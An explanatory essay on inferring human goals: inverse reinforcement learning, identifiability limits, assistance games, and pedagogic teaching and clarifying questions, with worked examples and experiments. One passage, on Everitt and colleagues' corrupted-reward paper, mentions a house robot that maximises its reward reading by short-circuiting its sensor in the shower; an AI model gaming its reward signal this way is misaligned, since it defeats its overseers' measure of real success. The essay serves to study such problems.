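# Do teaching and asking reveal what a person wants? Interaction and the identifiability of goals

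## Why does watching people not reveal what they want?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that aims to work out what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer assigns each outcome a number, called a reward, for how good it is, and a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. This works well for chess, where a win can count 1 and a loss −1, but badly for housework, because nobody knows which numbers describe a properly cleaned table. In 2000 the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed working backwards from a capable person's behaviour to the reward that explains it.

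The method has practical uses. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a model of travellers' preferences in Google Maps, which they believe is the method's largest published application. Its builders fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Economists work on the same problem under another name. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, so there is little record of how Danes behave when cars are cheap. A group of economists inferred car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then used those preferences to predict behaviour under lower taxes.

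A machine that serves a person (the principal) needs to work out that person's goal, because merely copying the principal would reproduce their mistakes and leave the machine with little to go on in a new situation. A machine that knew the goal could pursue it better than the principal does. But any stretch of behaviour fits many goals, and even perfect observation would leave more than one possible.

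### States, actions, policies and rewards

Suppose Ruth walks home from the station every evening and buys a cake at a bakery on the way. At each moment she is in some state, such as being at a certain corner, in the bakery, or at her own door. In each state she can take certain actions, such as turning left or buying a cake, and each action leads to another state, either with certainty or with some probability. Her policy is the rule that gives her action in every state, including at corners where she has never stood. In this formal model, her goal is her reward function, which assigns a number to each state, or to each action in each state. For example, arriving home might be worth 10 and eating cake 2.

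Ruth's actions affect what she can do later, so a good choice depends on more than its immediate reward. Q(s, a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a in state s and chooses as well as possible from then on, with later rewards discounted. A perfectly rational Ruth would always take the action with the highest Q.

Real people do not, and many methods therefore assume a noisily rational person, or "Boltzmann-rational" in much of the literature. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula as

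P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over every action b open to the person in state s. The number β measures reliability. At β = 0 the person picks at random. If buying the cake beats walking on by one unit of value, a person with β = 1 buys it 73 per cent of the time and a person with β = 5 more than 99 per cent of the time. As β grows without limit, the person becomes perfectly rational.

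A rule of this kind, which links a goal to behaviour, is called a response model. The noisily rational model is widely used, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes it, with a fixed β, as the standard model of the people whose judgements train chatbots. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) traces the formula to the consistency condition that a person's relative preference between two actions must not depend on which other actions are available. This condition fails when options are near-duplicates. If the options are ten paraphrases of one answer and a single different answer, all equally good, the formula gives the paraphrases a combined probability of about 91 per cent.

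### What stays open when the response model is known

A goal is identifiable if unlimited data would rule out every other goal, whichever response model still allowed is paired with it. Suppose for now that the machine knows Ruth's response model. Her goal may still not be identifiable, for two reasons that Amin and Singh (2016) distinguished in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

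Representational ambiguity arises because different numbers can express the same goal. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by ten, leaves the best course of action unchanged in every possible environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states therefore express the same goal as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh add the case of someone who is indifferent to everything. Any behaviour is optimal for that person, so no observation can rule out indifference.

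When a person is noisily rational, their choices don't separate the scale of their rewards from how reliably they choose. Doubling all of Ruth's rewards and halving her β leaves the formula's probabilities unchanged, so her choices reveal only the product of β and the scale of the rewards, as Pitis points out. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) explains that a highly rational player with little at stake looks just like a highly irrational player with a great deal at stake. We can still pick Ruth's best route home, but we can't separate how much she cares, which is part of her goal, from how careful she is, which is part of the response model.

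Experimental ambiguity comes from having seen too few situations. Amin and Singh draw a maze in which an agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x rewards it, or perhaps another square, y, also rewards it a little, and the agent picks a shortest path through y whenever there is one. We can only tell which is true by moving the walls. In one rearranged maze, the agent heads for y when x is at least eleven steps away and y is at most four. Ruth's bakery may be such a y. It is on her shortest way home, and the first evening that roadworks sent her another way would show whether it draws her.

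Rawat and Rust describe a reward that can fit a person's behaviour perfectly in one environment without capturing her goal. The reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that she takes it. Under a close variant of the noisily rational model, in which people allow for the noise in their own later choices, this reward reproduces any behaviour. In that variant, the value of a state is the logarithm of Σ exp(Q). With this reward, the sum equals the total of the action probabilities, which is 1, so every state has value zero. Ruth would then turn left at the chemist's for the sake of turning left, regardless of where it led. If the council rebuilt the streets so that left led away from her home, we would still predict that she turns left.

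Skalse and Abate prove the general point for the standard response models. The remaining ambiguity is harmless if the machine uses the inferred reward in the environment where it learned it, but may not be in a new environment. Observing the person in more varied environments can reduce the ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics can determine the reward up to a constant. That proof, like the other results so far, assumes that the response model is known.

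### When the person's rationality is unknown too

Ruth buys a cake every evening. Perhaps she likes cake and acts sensibly. Perhaps she wants to lose weight but gives in whenever she smells cake. Or perhaps she detests cake and consistently chooses what she detests. The last explanation is absurd, but all three fit her behavior. Watching her take a new route because of roadworks would not tell us which is right, because we could adjust our assumptions about her lapses to fit whatever she did there.

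Researchers had already worked on parts of this problem. Owain Evans and colleagues, for instance, built methods that infer a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future. They also showed that treating such biases as random noise can lead to wrong inferences, since a person who makes the same mistake every day looks like someone who wants the result. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without knowing in advance which biases to look for.

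The model represents a person as a pair made up of a reward function R, with values between −1 and 1, and a planner p, which maps a reward function to a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π, and the machine's task is to find the right pair among the compatible ones.

The observer in this set-up knows far more than any real observer would. It knows the environment and Ruth's complete policy, meaning what she would do in every state. It can already predict her behavior perfectly, so if it is still unsure what she wants, watching her for longer won't help.

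Ruth's behaviour does not rule out any goal. By Theorem 1, for every policy π and every reward function R, there exists a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The second half of the theorem is that any planner capable of producing π will produce it for some reward function, so Ruth's behaviour rules out only the very few planners that cannot produce it.

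Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call this proof trivial, and readers may feel cheated by it because the planner it uses is plainly silly. Some planners are likelier than others, and a statistician would weight them accordingly. The likelihood of a policy π given a goal R is then a sum over planners p, P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p), but the weights P(p) have to come from somewhere other than the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

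The rest of their argument relies mainly on three compatible pairs, which they call degenerate. Each is built entirely from the policy. R_π is the reward function that gives 1 to whatever action the policy takes in a state and 0 to every other action. A greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reverse of a planner p, written −p, responds to every reward function R as p would respond to −R.

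| Pair | What Ruth wants | How Ruth plans |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Nothing; all outcomes are equal to her | She follows her routine whatever her goal |
| Greedy planner, R_π | To do at each moment exactly what she does | She always takes the best immediate action |
| Reversed greedy planner, −R_π | To avoid doing what she does | She always takes the worst immediate action |

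On the first two accounts Ruth never makes a mistake, while on the last every choice she makes is a mistake. The reversal also works on any other pair. If (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour, so is (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel. So for every sensible account of Ruth, there is another that fits the same behaviour but says she wants the opposite.

### How much a wrong guess can cost

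A cautious machine might look for a course of action that is tolerable whatever Ruth wants. Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound on how far this can succeed from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). That paper concerns machines whose reward signal may be wrong, such as a house robot that gets the maximum reading by standing in the shower and short-circuiting its sensor. A policy's regret is how much less reward it earns than the best policy. Everitt and colleagues proved that if every reward function and every corruption of the signal is possible, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as the highest regret of any policy.

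The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let the opposite of R be 1 − R. For every way of corrupting R, some way of corrupting 1 − R produces the same signals, so the signals can't show which of the two worlds the machine is in. Over t steps, a policy that earns G in the R world earns t − G in the opposite one. If the best policy in the R world earns M and the worst earns m, the machine's regret is M − G in that world and G − m in the opposite one. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of that or more. Choosing the R for which M − m is largest gives the bound. For example, if the best policy earns 100 units more than the worst, every policy has a regret of at least 50 in one of the two worlds.

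Ruth's case has the same structure, because her behaviour is compatible with both R and −R. But the bound describes the worst case over all conceivable goals, including those of someone who hates cake, and does not predict how much a machine would lose in practice. Everitt and colleagues call their own result unsurprising, since allowing every corruption removes any connection between the signal and the truth.

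### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Theorems like this are common in the study of learning, where they are called "no free lunch" theorems, and the usual response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem here, even though "Ruth likes cake" looks simpler than "Ruth hates cake and always picks what she hates".

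They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. A program that produces a compatible pair can produce the policy with one more instruction, which applies p to R, so no compatible pair is much simpler than the policy itself. A program that produces the policy can also produce each degenerate pair with a short addition. For the indifferent planner, it wraps the policy in a function that ignores its input and appends a zero. The degenerate pairs are therefore hardly more complex than the policy, which puts them within a small constant c of the simplest compatible pair (Proposition 7). A pair and its mirror image also lie within c of each other, since reversing both members takes only a few symbols (Proposition 8).

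Both propositions depend on the programming language. One could design a language in which the sensible account of Ruth is the single character 0 and every other account is enormously long, so that choosing the simplest account would immediately identify her goal. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, one in which the few operations they use, such as negating a pair or finding the largest of several numbers, add at most c to a program's length. They leave it to intuition how small c must be, and what makes a language reasonable in general is a long-standing open question. Even small differences in length matter, because a standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit, so a difference of ten bits is a factor of about a thousand. A given language might well favour the sensible account of Ruth over its mirror image by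 that much, but another, equally reasonable, might favour the mirror image, and her behaviour gives no basis for choosing between the languages.

Other measures of simplicity do not solve the problem either. Penalising running time seems to count against the greedy planner, which has to run the policy once for every available action, but it can take a shortcut if planners are allowed to read the program that computes the reward. The indifferent planner does not need these repeated runs at all. Penalising only the complexity of the reward favours the zero reward, and penalising only the complexity of the planner favours the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex rules out the three degenerate pairs, but a pair that uses the indifferent planner in half of the states and the greedy planner in the rest can still meet this requirement.

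This much is proved, given a reasonable language. Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the sensible account is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would push the machine away from the truth. This is their Conjecture 9, which they argue for but do not prove. One argument is that human bias is intricate. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. The effect seems to have been larger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of a person would have to get the sizes of such effects right. But the policy already contains all these quirks, since it lists what the person does in every state, so intricacy alone does not make the sensible account more complex than the policy.

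Their second argument is meant to fill that gap. Judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and between people, and one person may change sides after hearing an argument. Choosing one account of Ruth therefore takes information that her policy does not contain. This seems right, but it shows only that there are many sensible accounts, not that the shortest of them is long. Finally, they point out that nobody has found a simple way to separate people's goals from their errors in centuries, though they grant that this is not proof.

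Even if the conjecture is false and the sensible account of Ruth is as simple as any, simplicity does not single it out. The degenerate pairs and the account's own mirror image are also near the minimum complexity.

### The same gap in today's training data

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) derives a similar result for the comparisons that train chatbots, in which a person sees two answers and picks the better one. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice equal η + β × (difference in value), where β is the attention the person gives to that particular pair and η is a default, such as a liking for a familiar format. Any values and any levels of attention can fit the data exactly if the default for each pair is set to whatever remains of the observed log-odds. The default plays the same role as the planner in Theorem 1. An even split between two answers may mean that they are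 equally good, or that one has a serious flaw that most people missed. Xing concludes that neither a larger model, nor a Bayesian prior, nor more comparisons of the same kind can resolve this ambiguity on their own.

Some evidence suggests that the simple model is wrong for such data. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, Xing found that the log-odds do not sum to zero around loops of three or more chatbots, and that sampling noise is too small to explain the discrepancy. No single scale of value can produce this pattern, but uneven attention can, and differences of taste among the voters might too.

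Yet people constantly infer one another's wishes, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about goals and lapses that they did not get from observation. People can also interact with the person they are trying to understand, which the observer in the theorem cannot do, or at least does not. So far, Ruth has walked home unaware that a machine was drawing conclusions about her, and the machine has not asked her anything. If she knew it was learning from her, she could act in ways that made her goals clearer. A machine that can speak could also ask her about them instead of waiting for roadworks.

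It is far from obvious that this gap closes when the person knows a machine is observing her and the machine may ask questions. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers an early scheme in which person and machine act together so that the person can resolve the machine's uncertainty, but argues that the ambiguity remains within a single task. A policy that covers every state would also already include how Ruth responds to questions.

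## How do assistance games make people teach and machines ask?

In an assistance game, a person and a machine share one payoff, but only the person knows what earns it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the game under that name as an alternative to inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns what a person wants by watching. The paper describes two flaws in watching. The first is that a machine that infers from Ruth's mornings that she wants coffee might try to get coffee for itself instead of bringing it to her. This is easy to fix by making Ruth's reward the machine's objective and leaving the machine to find out what that reward is. The second flaw is harder to fix, because inverse reinforcement learning assumes Ruth behaves as if nobody were learning from her. Making coffee as efficiently as possible is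 a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps and show where the spare coffee is, and a good pupil would ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

Formally, the game has a set of states S, a set of actions for each player, and a rule T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) that gives the probability of each next state when the person does a_H and the machine does a_R. It also has a set Θ of possible goals, a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that depends on the goal θ, a discount on later rewards, and a prior P₀, which gives the probability of each starting state and goal. The game begins with a state and a goal drawn from P₀. Only the person sees the goal, but both players know P₀. At every step both players see the state, act, see what the other did and earn the same reward. The machine doesn't observe that reward, so its only evidence about the goal is what the person does.

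The machine's belief is the probability it assigns to each goal. After each of the person's actions, it updates this belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × π_H(a_H | s, b, θ).

Here π_H is the person's policy, the probability that someone with goal θ does a_H in state s when the machine's belief is b. This is a response model, and the machine cannot update its belief without one.

Games in which the players know different things are usually very hard to solve, because each player has to reason about what the other believes about them. An assistance game is simpler because the only private information is θ, which the person knows and the machine doesn't. The game can be recast as a problem for a hypothetical coordinator who sees everything both players see, but not θ. Before each step, the coordinator gives the machine an action and the person a rule, such as "tomatoes if you want soup, bread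 if you want a sandwich". This is a standard kind of planning problem, with one planner and one hidden fact. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the coordinator can match the total reward of any pair of policies in the game. They also show that some best pair depends only on the current state and the machine's belief, so the machine needs no other record of the past. Real people have no coordinator, and the researchers concede that programming both players to follow a joint plan is infeasible.

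### Why acting as if alone is not the best policy

In the paper's small example, Ruth moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The machine then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each, and the game ends. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Only Ruth knows θ, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she acts as if alone, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A machine that assumes she cares only about her own two items concludes that θ is below 0.5. It does best to act on the average of those values, 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. Fifty of each would have been worth 50. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the machine's, because it infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of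 each.

Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), while one of each item followed by 50 of each is worth 51. The mixed choice is therefore better when θ is above 41/92, about 0.446, and by symmetry it stays better until θ reaches 51/92, about 0.554. A person acting alone would choose it only when θ is exactly 0.5.

The rules do not reward teaching itself. Ruth teaches because a better-informed machine earns her more, and the machine learns from her for the same reason. The example proves that expert behaviour can be the wrong thing to demonstrate, but teaching raises the joint reward, averaged over all values of θ, only from 69 to about 69.3. The gain is small because teaching changes Ruth's choice only when she is nearly indifferent.

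Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a clear advantage in a simulated navigation task. A simulated person first steered a robot over a grid on which some areas were worth more than others. The robot inferred the rewards by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, and then had to collect reward by itself from a random starting point. In the run they illustrate, an expert went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. A teacher visited both valuable areas. The teacher's path τ maximised

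φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²,

where φ(τ) records how much of each feature of the map the path takes in, φ_θ is what the robot would expect to see from someone with goal θ, and η sets the weight on teaching.

They compared an expert with a teacher on 500 randomly drawn reward functions, once with three features and once with ten. Teaching did better on all three measures: the reward the robot lost through wrong inferences, the error in the inferred rewards, and the error in the behaviour they implied (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 on each). The robot did best when it expected a moderately noisy person. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing. If it expected perfection, too many reward functions predicted the same path, so the teacher couldn't show the robot which one was right. No real people took part, though, and the simulated teacher knew how the robot learned.

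### Why the machine asks

The shared payoff also gives the machine a reason to ask questions. Suppose Ruth makes nothing and the machine may ask her for θ before it starts. Without asking, its best choice is to make 50 of each, which is worth 50. If it knew θ, it would make 90 of one kind whenever θ was below 4/9 or above 5/9, and its average reward would rise to about 67.8. The answer is therefore worth about 17.8, and the machine should ask whenever asking lowers the pair's reward by less than that. A question is worth nothing if its answer would not change what the machine makes, even if the answer would reveal a lot about Ruth.

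In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to assistants built on language models. Their program, REVOIR, keeps a handful of guesses about what the user wants and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. For each possible question, it simulates the user's answers, estimates how much better it could act afterwards, and subtracts a penalty for asking and answering. It asks only if doing so still seems better than acting at once.

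In a simulated kitchen where users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of those preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. In a separate question-answering task, REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, while every rival method asked more. However, language models played all the users, and REVOIR needed a fixed model of how a user answers. That model differed from the one playing the users, so the test allowed for some error in REVOIR's model of the user.

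### From literal to pragmatic

Ruth can use the paperclip and staple as a message because she predicts how the machine will interpret them. Once the machine takes her prediction into account, its interpretation changes too. Milli and Dragan (2019) set out the steps in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, using the example of a machine that must learn whether it may walk on the grass. The pavement is already known to be allowed. Suppose that the grass is equally likely beforehand to be allowed or forbidden, and that Ruth finds both routes equally good if it is allowed. Let d be her demonstration and r the reward function.

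1. A literal person acts for the reward alone, with P₀(d | r) ∝ exp(r(d)). If the grass is allowed, Ruth takes each route half the time. If it is forbidden, and the penalty is large, she always takes the pavement.
2. A literal machine applies Bayes' rule to that behaviour, with Q₀(r | d) ∝ P₀(d | r). When Ruth takes the pavement, it gives a probability of 1/3 that the grass is allowed. When she takes the grass, it is certain.
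3. A pedagogic person favours demonstrations that lead the literal machine to the truth, with P₁(d | r) ∝ Q₀(r | d). If the grass is allowed, walking on it gives the truth a probability of 1 and the pavement gives it 1/3, so Ruth now takes the grass three times out of four.
4. A pragmatic machine applies Bayes' rule to the pedagogic person, with Q₁(r | d) ∝ P₁(d | r). When Ruth takes the pavement, the probability that the grass is allowed is now only 1/5.

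Further rounds lower it to 1/7, then 1/9, and so on towards zero, where taking the pavement means "keep off the grass". Ruth's walk is the same in every round, so the machine learns more from it only by assuming more about why she chose it.

The pedagogic person in this example wants only to be understood. In an assistance game she wants a good result, and teaches only as far as that helps. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, combined this idea with the noisily rational model. Their person sees the machine's action a_R and then chooses with probability

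π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ)).

Q is the total reward the person and the machine can expect together, and it depends on the machine's belief b. An action that corrects the belief therefore has a higher Q if the machine can use the correction. The machine also uses this formula to interpret her actions. The definition is circular, since Q depends on how the machine will interpret an action and the interpretation depends on Q. To handle this, Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end of the game to find, at each step, a policy and an interpretation that are consistent with each other, although more than one such pair may exist. They assume that the person can work out the machine's belief, and they treat her mistakes about it as part of the noise.

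### Teaching in a simulated kitchen

Fisac and colleagues tried their model on a simulated cook who wants soup, with a machine that initially believes she wants salad. The cook acts the same way with a literal machine and a pragmatic one, and on the second turn she waits. The literal machine fails to work out what she wants. The pragmatic machine infers that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, and it helps her make soup.

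They then used four recipes and a machine that started with equal probabilities for all four. The table gives the share of games in which the pair cooked the right meal.

| Reliability of the person | Literal person, literal machine | Pedagogic person, pragmatic machine |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1 the cook is too erratic to communicate much. The gain is large with more reliable cooks, but these cooks are simulations that follow the same formula the pragmatic machine uses to interpret them.

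Solving even these small games takes a lot of computation. The coordinator has to choose among rules that each assign the person an action for every possible goal, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of goals. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) avoid searching through all the rules in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Because the person knows the goal, the planner can calculate her best action from the machine's plan. With three recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to about a tenth of a second. The method also works for people who choose imperfectly, provided that their choices depend on Q in a known way.

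In one of their games, a sandwich takes one meat and two bread, while soup takes one meat, one bread and two tomatoes. The machine begins with meat. A literal person who wants soup may prepare any of the ingredients, including bread, which a sandwich also needs. A pedagogic person prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing wastes a turn, but the machine can infer that she wants a sandwich, because she would have prepared tomatoes for soup. Across games with different numbers of recipes, the pedagogic person and pragmatic machine always made the right meal, while the literal pair failed up to half the time.

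Malik and colleagues also tested what happens when the machine is wrong about how the person behaves. On average across the machine's assumptions, pedagogic people got the right meal more than 90 per cent of the time, even when they were noisy. Literal people got it about 70 per cent of the time if they were rational and 40 per cent if they were noisy. A machine that expected a rational literal person still made the right meal every time for a rational pedagogic person. In this cooking task, most of the benefit came from the person's teaching rather than from the machine expecting it.

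### Do people teach?

All these teachers were simulated. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) reported two experiments on real people, each with sixty online participants. In both, some participants had to do a task and others had to show it to someone else.

In the first task, participants had to reach one of three possible goals on a grid, and they knew which one held the reward. The "do" group earned a bonus for reaching it, while the "show" group's bonus depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. Arriving at the goal would reveal it anyway, but people in the "show" group tended to choose routes that ruled out the other goals early. For example, to reach the goal at the upper right, they went up first and then right, so that they wouldn't seem to be heading for the lower right. They took such routes on an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared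 with 1.05 in the "do" group.

In the second experiment, tiles of three colours lay on the way to a goal, and each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, which made eight possible reward functions. People in the "do" group took efficient routes. People in the "show" group made detours over several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when plain ones were available, and walked back and forth. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, against 0.10 in the "do" group. Both groups earned about the same from their own moves (p = 0.80), since extra steps on safe tiles lost no points. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much people would give up to teach.

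The participants expected another person to learn from them, but Ho and colleagues measured learning with a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that a person is simply doing the task, not teaching it. The algorithm recovered the rewards more accurately when participants were showing how to do the task than when they were just doing it. However, when Milli and Dragan reanalysed the data, a machine that assumed participants were teaching did no better than one that assumed they were just doing the task.

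These people taught because the experimenters asked and paid them to. Malik and colleagues ran a pilot in which twelve people, most with technical backgrounds, cooked with two virtual robots. The participants knew that one was a "student" that expected teaching and the other an "observer" that did not. The student did only marginally better overall (p = 0.08), and its advantage was clear only in the hardest game, which had five recipes. Ten of the twelve preferred the student. Many said they had behaved much the same with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients to eliminate wrong recipes as fast as possible. This suggests that people may teach a machine even when it doesn't expect them to, but the group was small and everyone knew the robots were trying to learn.

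### How far machines can solve these games

Until recently, researchers could solve only games with fewer than twenty possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The person and the machine build a house in the video game Minecraft, but only the person sees the blueprint. Both gain a point for each correct change to the building and lose a point for each wrong one.

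A standard reinforcement learning method failed because most of the assistant's changes early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. A neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next action, and a search method adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses these predictions to plan. With a simulated person, the assistant cut the person's building actions from 245 to 179 and built about 26 per cent of the house, compared with 3 per cent for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper.

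Sixteen people then built the same house alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitating assistant and with a human expert. They rated helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 for AssistanceZero, 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert, and they needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. In one case it built the walls a block too high, and after the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

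The assistant's training depended on a model of the person, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models. Those that assumed a rational or noisily rational person predicted real players poorly and produced the worst assistants. The best models combined planning with imitation of real players, based on 18 recorded sessions by five people. These models include no explicit reasoning about what the machine believes, so they reproduce teaching only to the extent that the recorded players taught. The researchers could build them because they had assigned the houses and therefore knew the goal behind each player's behaviour. They wouldn't have that information for people who bring their own goals.

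*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. Over many rounds, the person and machine together earn at least about 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. However, the machine in these games sees the reward after each round, which gives it evidence about the goal that the machine in the original game lacks.

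### What the framework takes as given

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns an observer who starts without a response model, but the machine in an assistance game starts with one and with three other things it does not learn from the person.

- Both players share a prior over goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), which studies a single round of teaching and interpretation, follows the usual practice of giving it to both. This lets the person calculate what the machine believes, but a real Ruth would not know which probabilities the machine started with.
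- The machine knows which goals are possible, and the true one is among them. If it considers only soup and sandwiches, it will treat whatever Ruth does as evidence for one or the other, even if she wants salad.
- The person knows her own goal. In the original game it also stays fixed. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let it change from round to round, but their person still sees it each time. Someone who is still working out what she wants does not fit either version.
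- The machine knows the person's policy or can compute it. If she is perfectly rational, or noisily rational with a known β, her policy follows from the rest of the game once the two players have settled on one way of reading each other. According to *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), earlier work on assistance could allow for a person's biases only if the designers knew them in advance. The machine in that paper forms beliefs about her biases as well as her goal, but it then needs a prior over biases too, and her behaviour alone cannot supply one.

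## What does a demonstration reveal when it is meant to teach?

When a demonstration is exactly right for two different goals, a machine that assumes the person is only pursuing a goal, not teaching it, can't tell which goal the person has. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fisac calculate how much such a machine can learn from a single action. They also prove that in some games, including one small enough to work by hand, a machine that expects to be taught can learn the whole goal from the same action.

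### A ceiling on literal interpretation

Ruth and a machine are building a shape from four blocks. Two are in place, one on top of the other. Ruth places the third block and the machine places the fourth, each either at the side or on top. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. They gain a point for each correct block and lose a point for each wrong one.

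| Ruth's block, then the machine's | Reward if she wants the wide shape | Reward if she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 2 | 0 |
| Side, top | 0 | 2 |
| Top, side | 0 | 2 |
| Top, top | −2 | 0 |

If a perfectly rational literal person wants the wide shape, she always puts her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, both places suit her equally well, and the model assumes that she picks each half the time. Let b be the probability that the machine gives the wide shape beforehand. After Ruth puts her block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

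b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

With b = 0.2 this is 0.33. The machine still treats the tall shape as twice as likely, so it puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If Ruth put her block on top instead, the machine would assign the tall shape a probability of 1 and complete it with a block at the side. Whenever b is below 1/3, the literal machine builds the tall shape whatever she does.

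Lazarski and Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. In the general two-goal case, k actions are tied for best for the true goal, and all of them are among the m actions tied for best for the other goal. Let b be the probability the literal machine gives the true goal before it sees an action. After it sees one of the k actions, that probability approaches mb / (mb + k(1 − b)) as the person becomes perfectly rational. This value is below 1 unless the machine had already ruled out the other goal. If k = m, it equals b, so the machine learns nothing from the action. In *One Step to Alignment*, a thesis on the same result, Lazarski (2026) traces the ceiling to the assumption that the person acts in isolation.

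The ceiling applies to a single action. If Ruth built the same shape many times, each block she placed at the side would double the odds in favour of the wide shape. If the odds started at 1 to 4, seven such blocks would raise them to 32 to 1, a probability of 97 per cent. The literal machine can therefore tell the two goals apart eventually, but not in time for the first shape. It must also assume that an indifferent Ruth chooses at random each time, not out of habit.

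### The same block as a message

A pragmatic machine reasons as it did in the earlier games. The pedagogic person judges each placement by how she expects a literal machine to respond. That imagined machine is noisily rational, with reliability β_M, and it treats Ruth as a perfectly rational literal person. With b = 0.2 and β_M = 1, the calculation is as follows.

1. If Ruth puts her block at the side, the imagined machine gives the wide shape a probability of 1/3. It expects 0.67 points from the side and 1.33 from the top. It therefore chooses the side with probability x = 1/(1 + e^0.67), or about 0.34.
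2. If she puts her block on top, the imagined machine is sure that she wants the tall shape. It expects 2 points from the side and none from the top, so it mistakenly chooses the top with probability y = 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12.
3. If Ruth wants the wide shape, the side is worth 2x = 0.68 to her and the top −2y = −0.24, so she prefers the side by 0.92. If she wants the tall shape, the side is worth 2(1 − x) = 1.32 and the top 2(1 − y) = 1.76, so she prefers the top by 0.44.
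4. If her own reliability is β, she chooses the side with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.92β)) when she wants the wide shape and 1/(1 + e^(0.44β)) when she wants the tall one.
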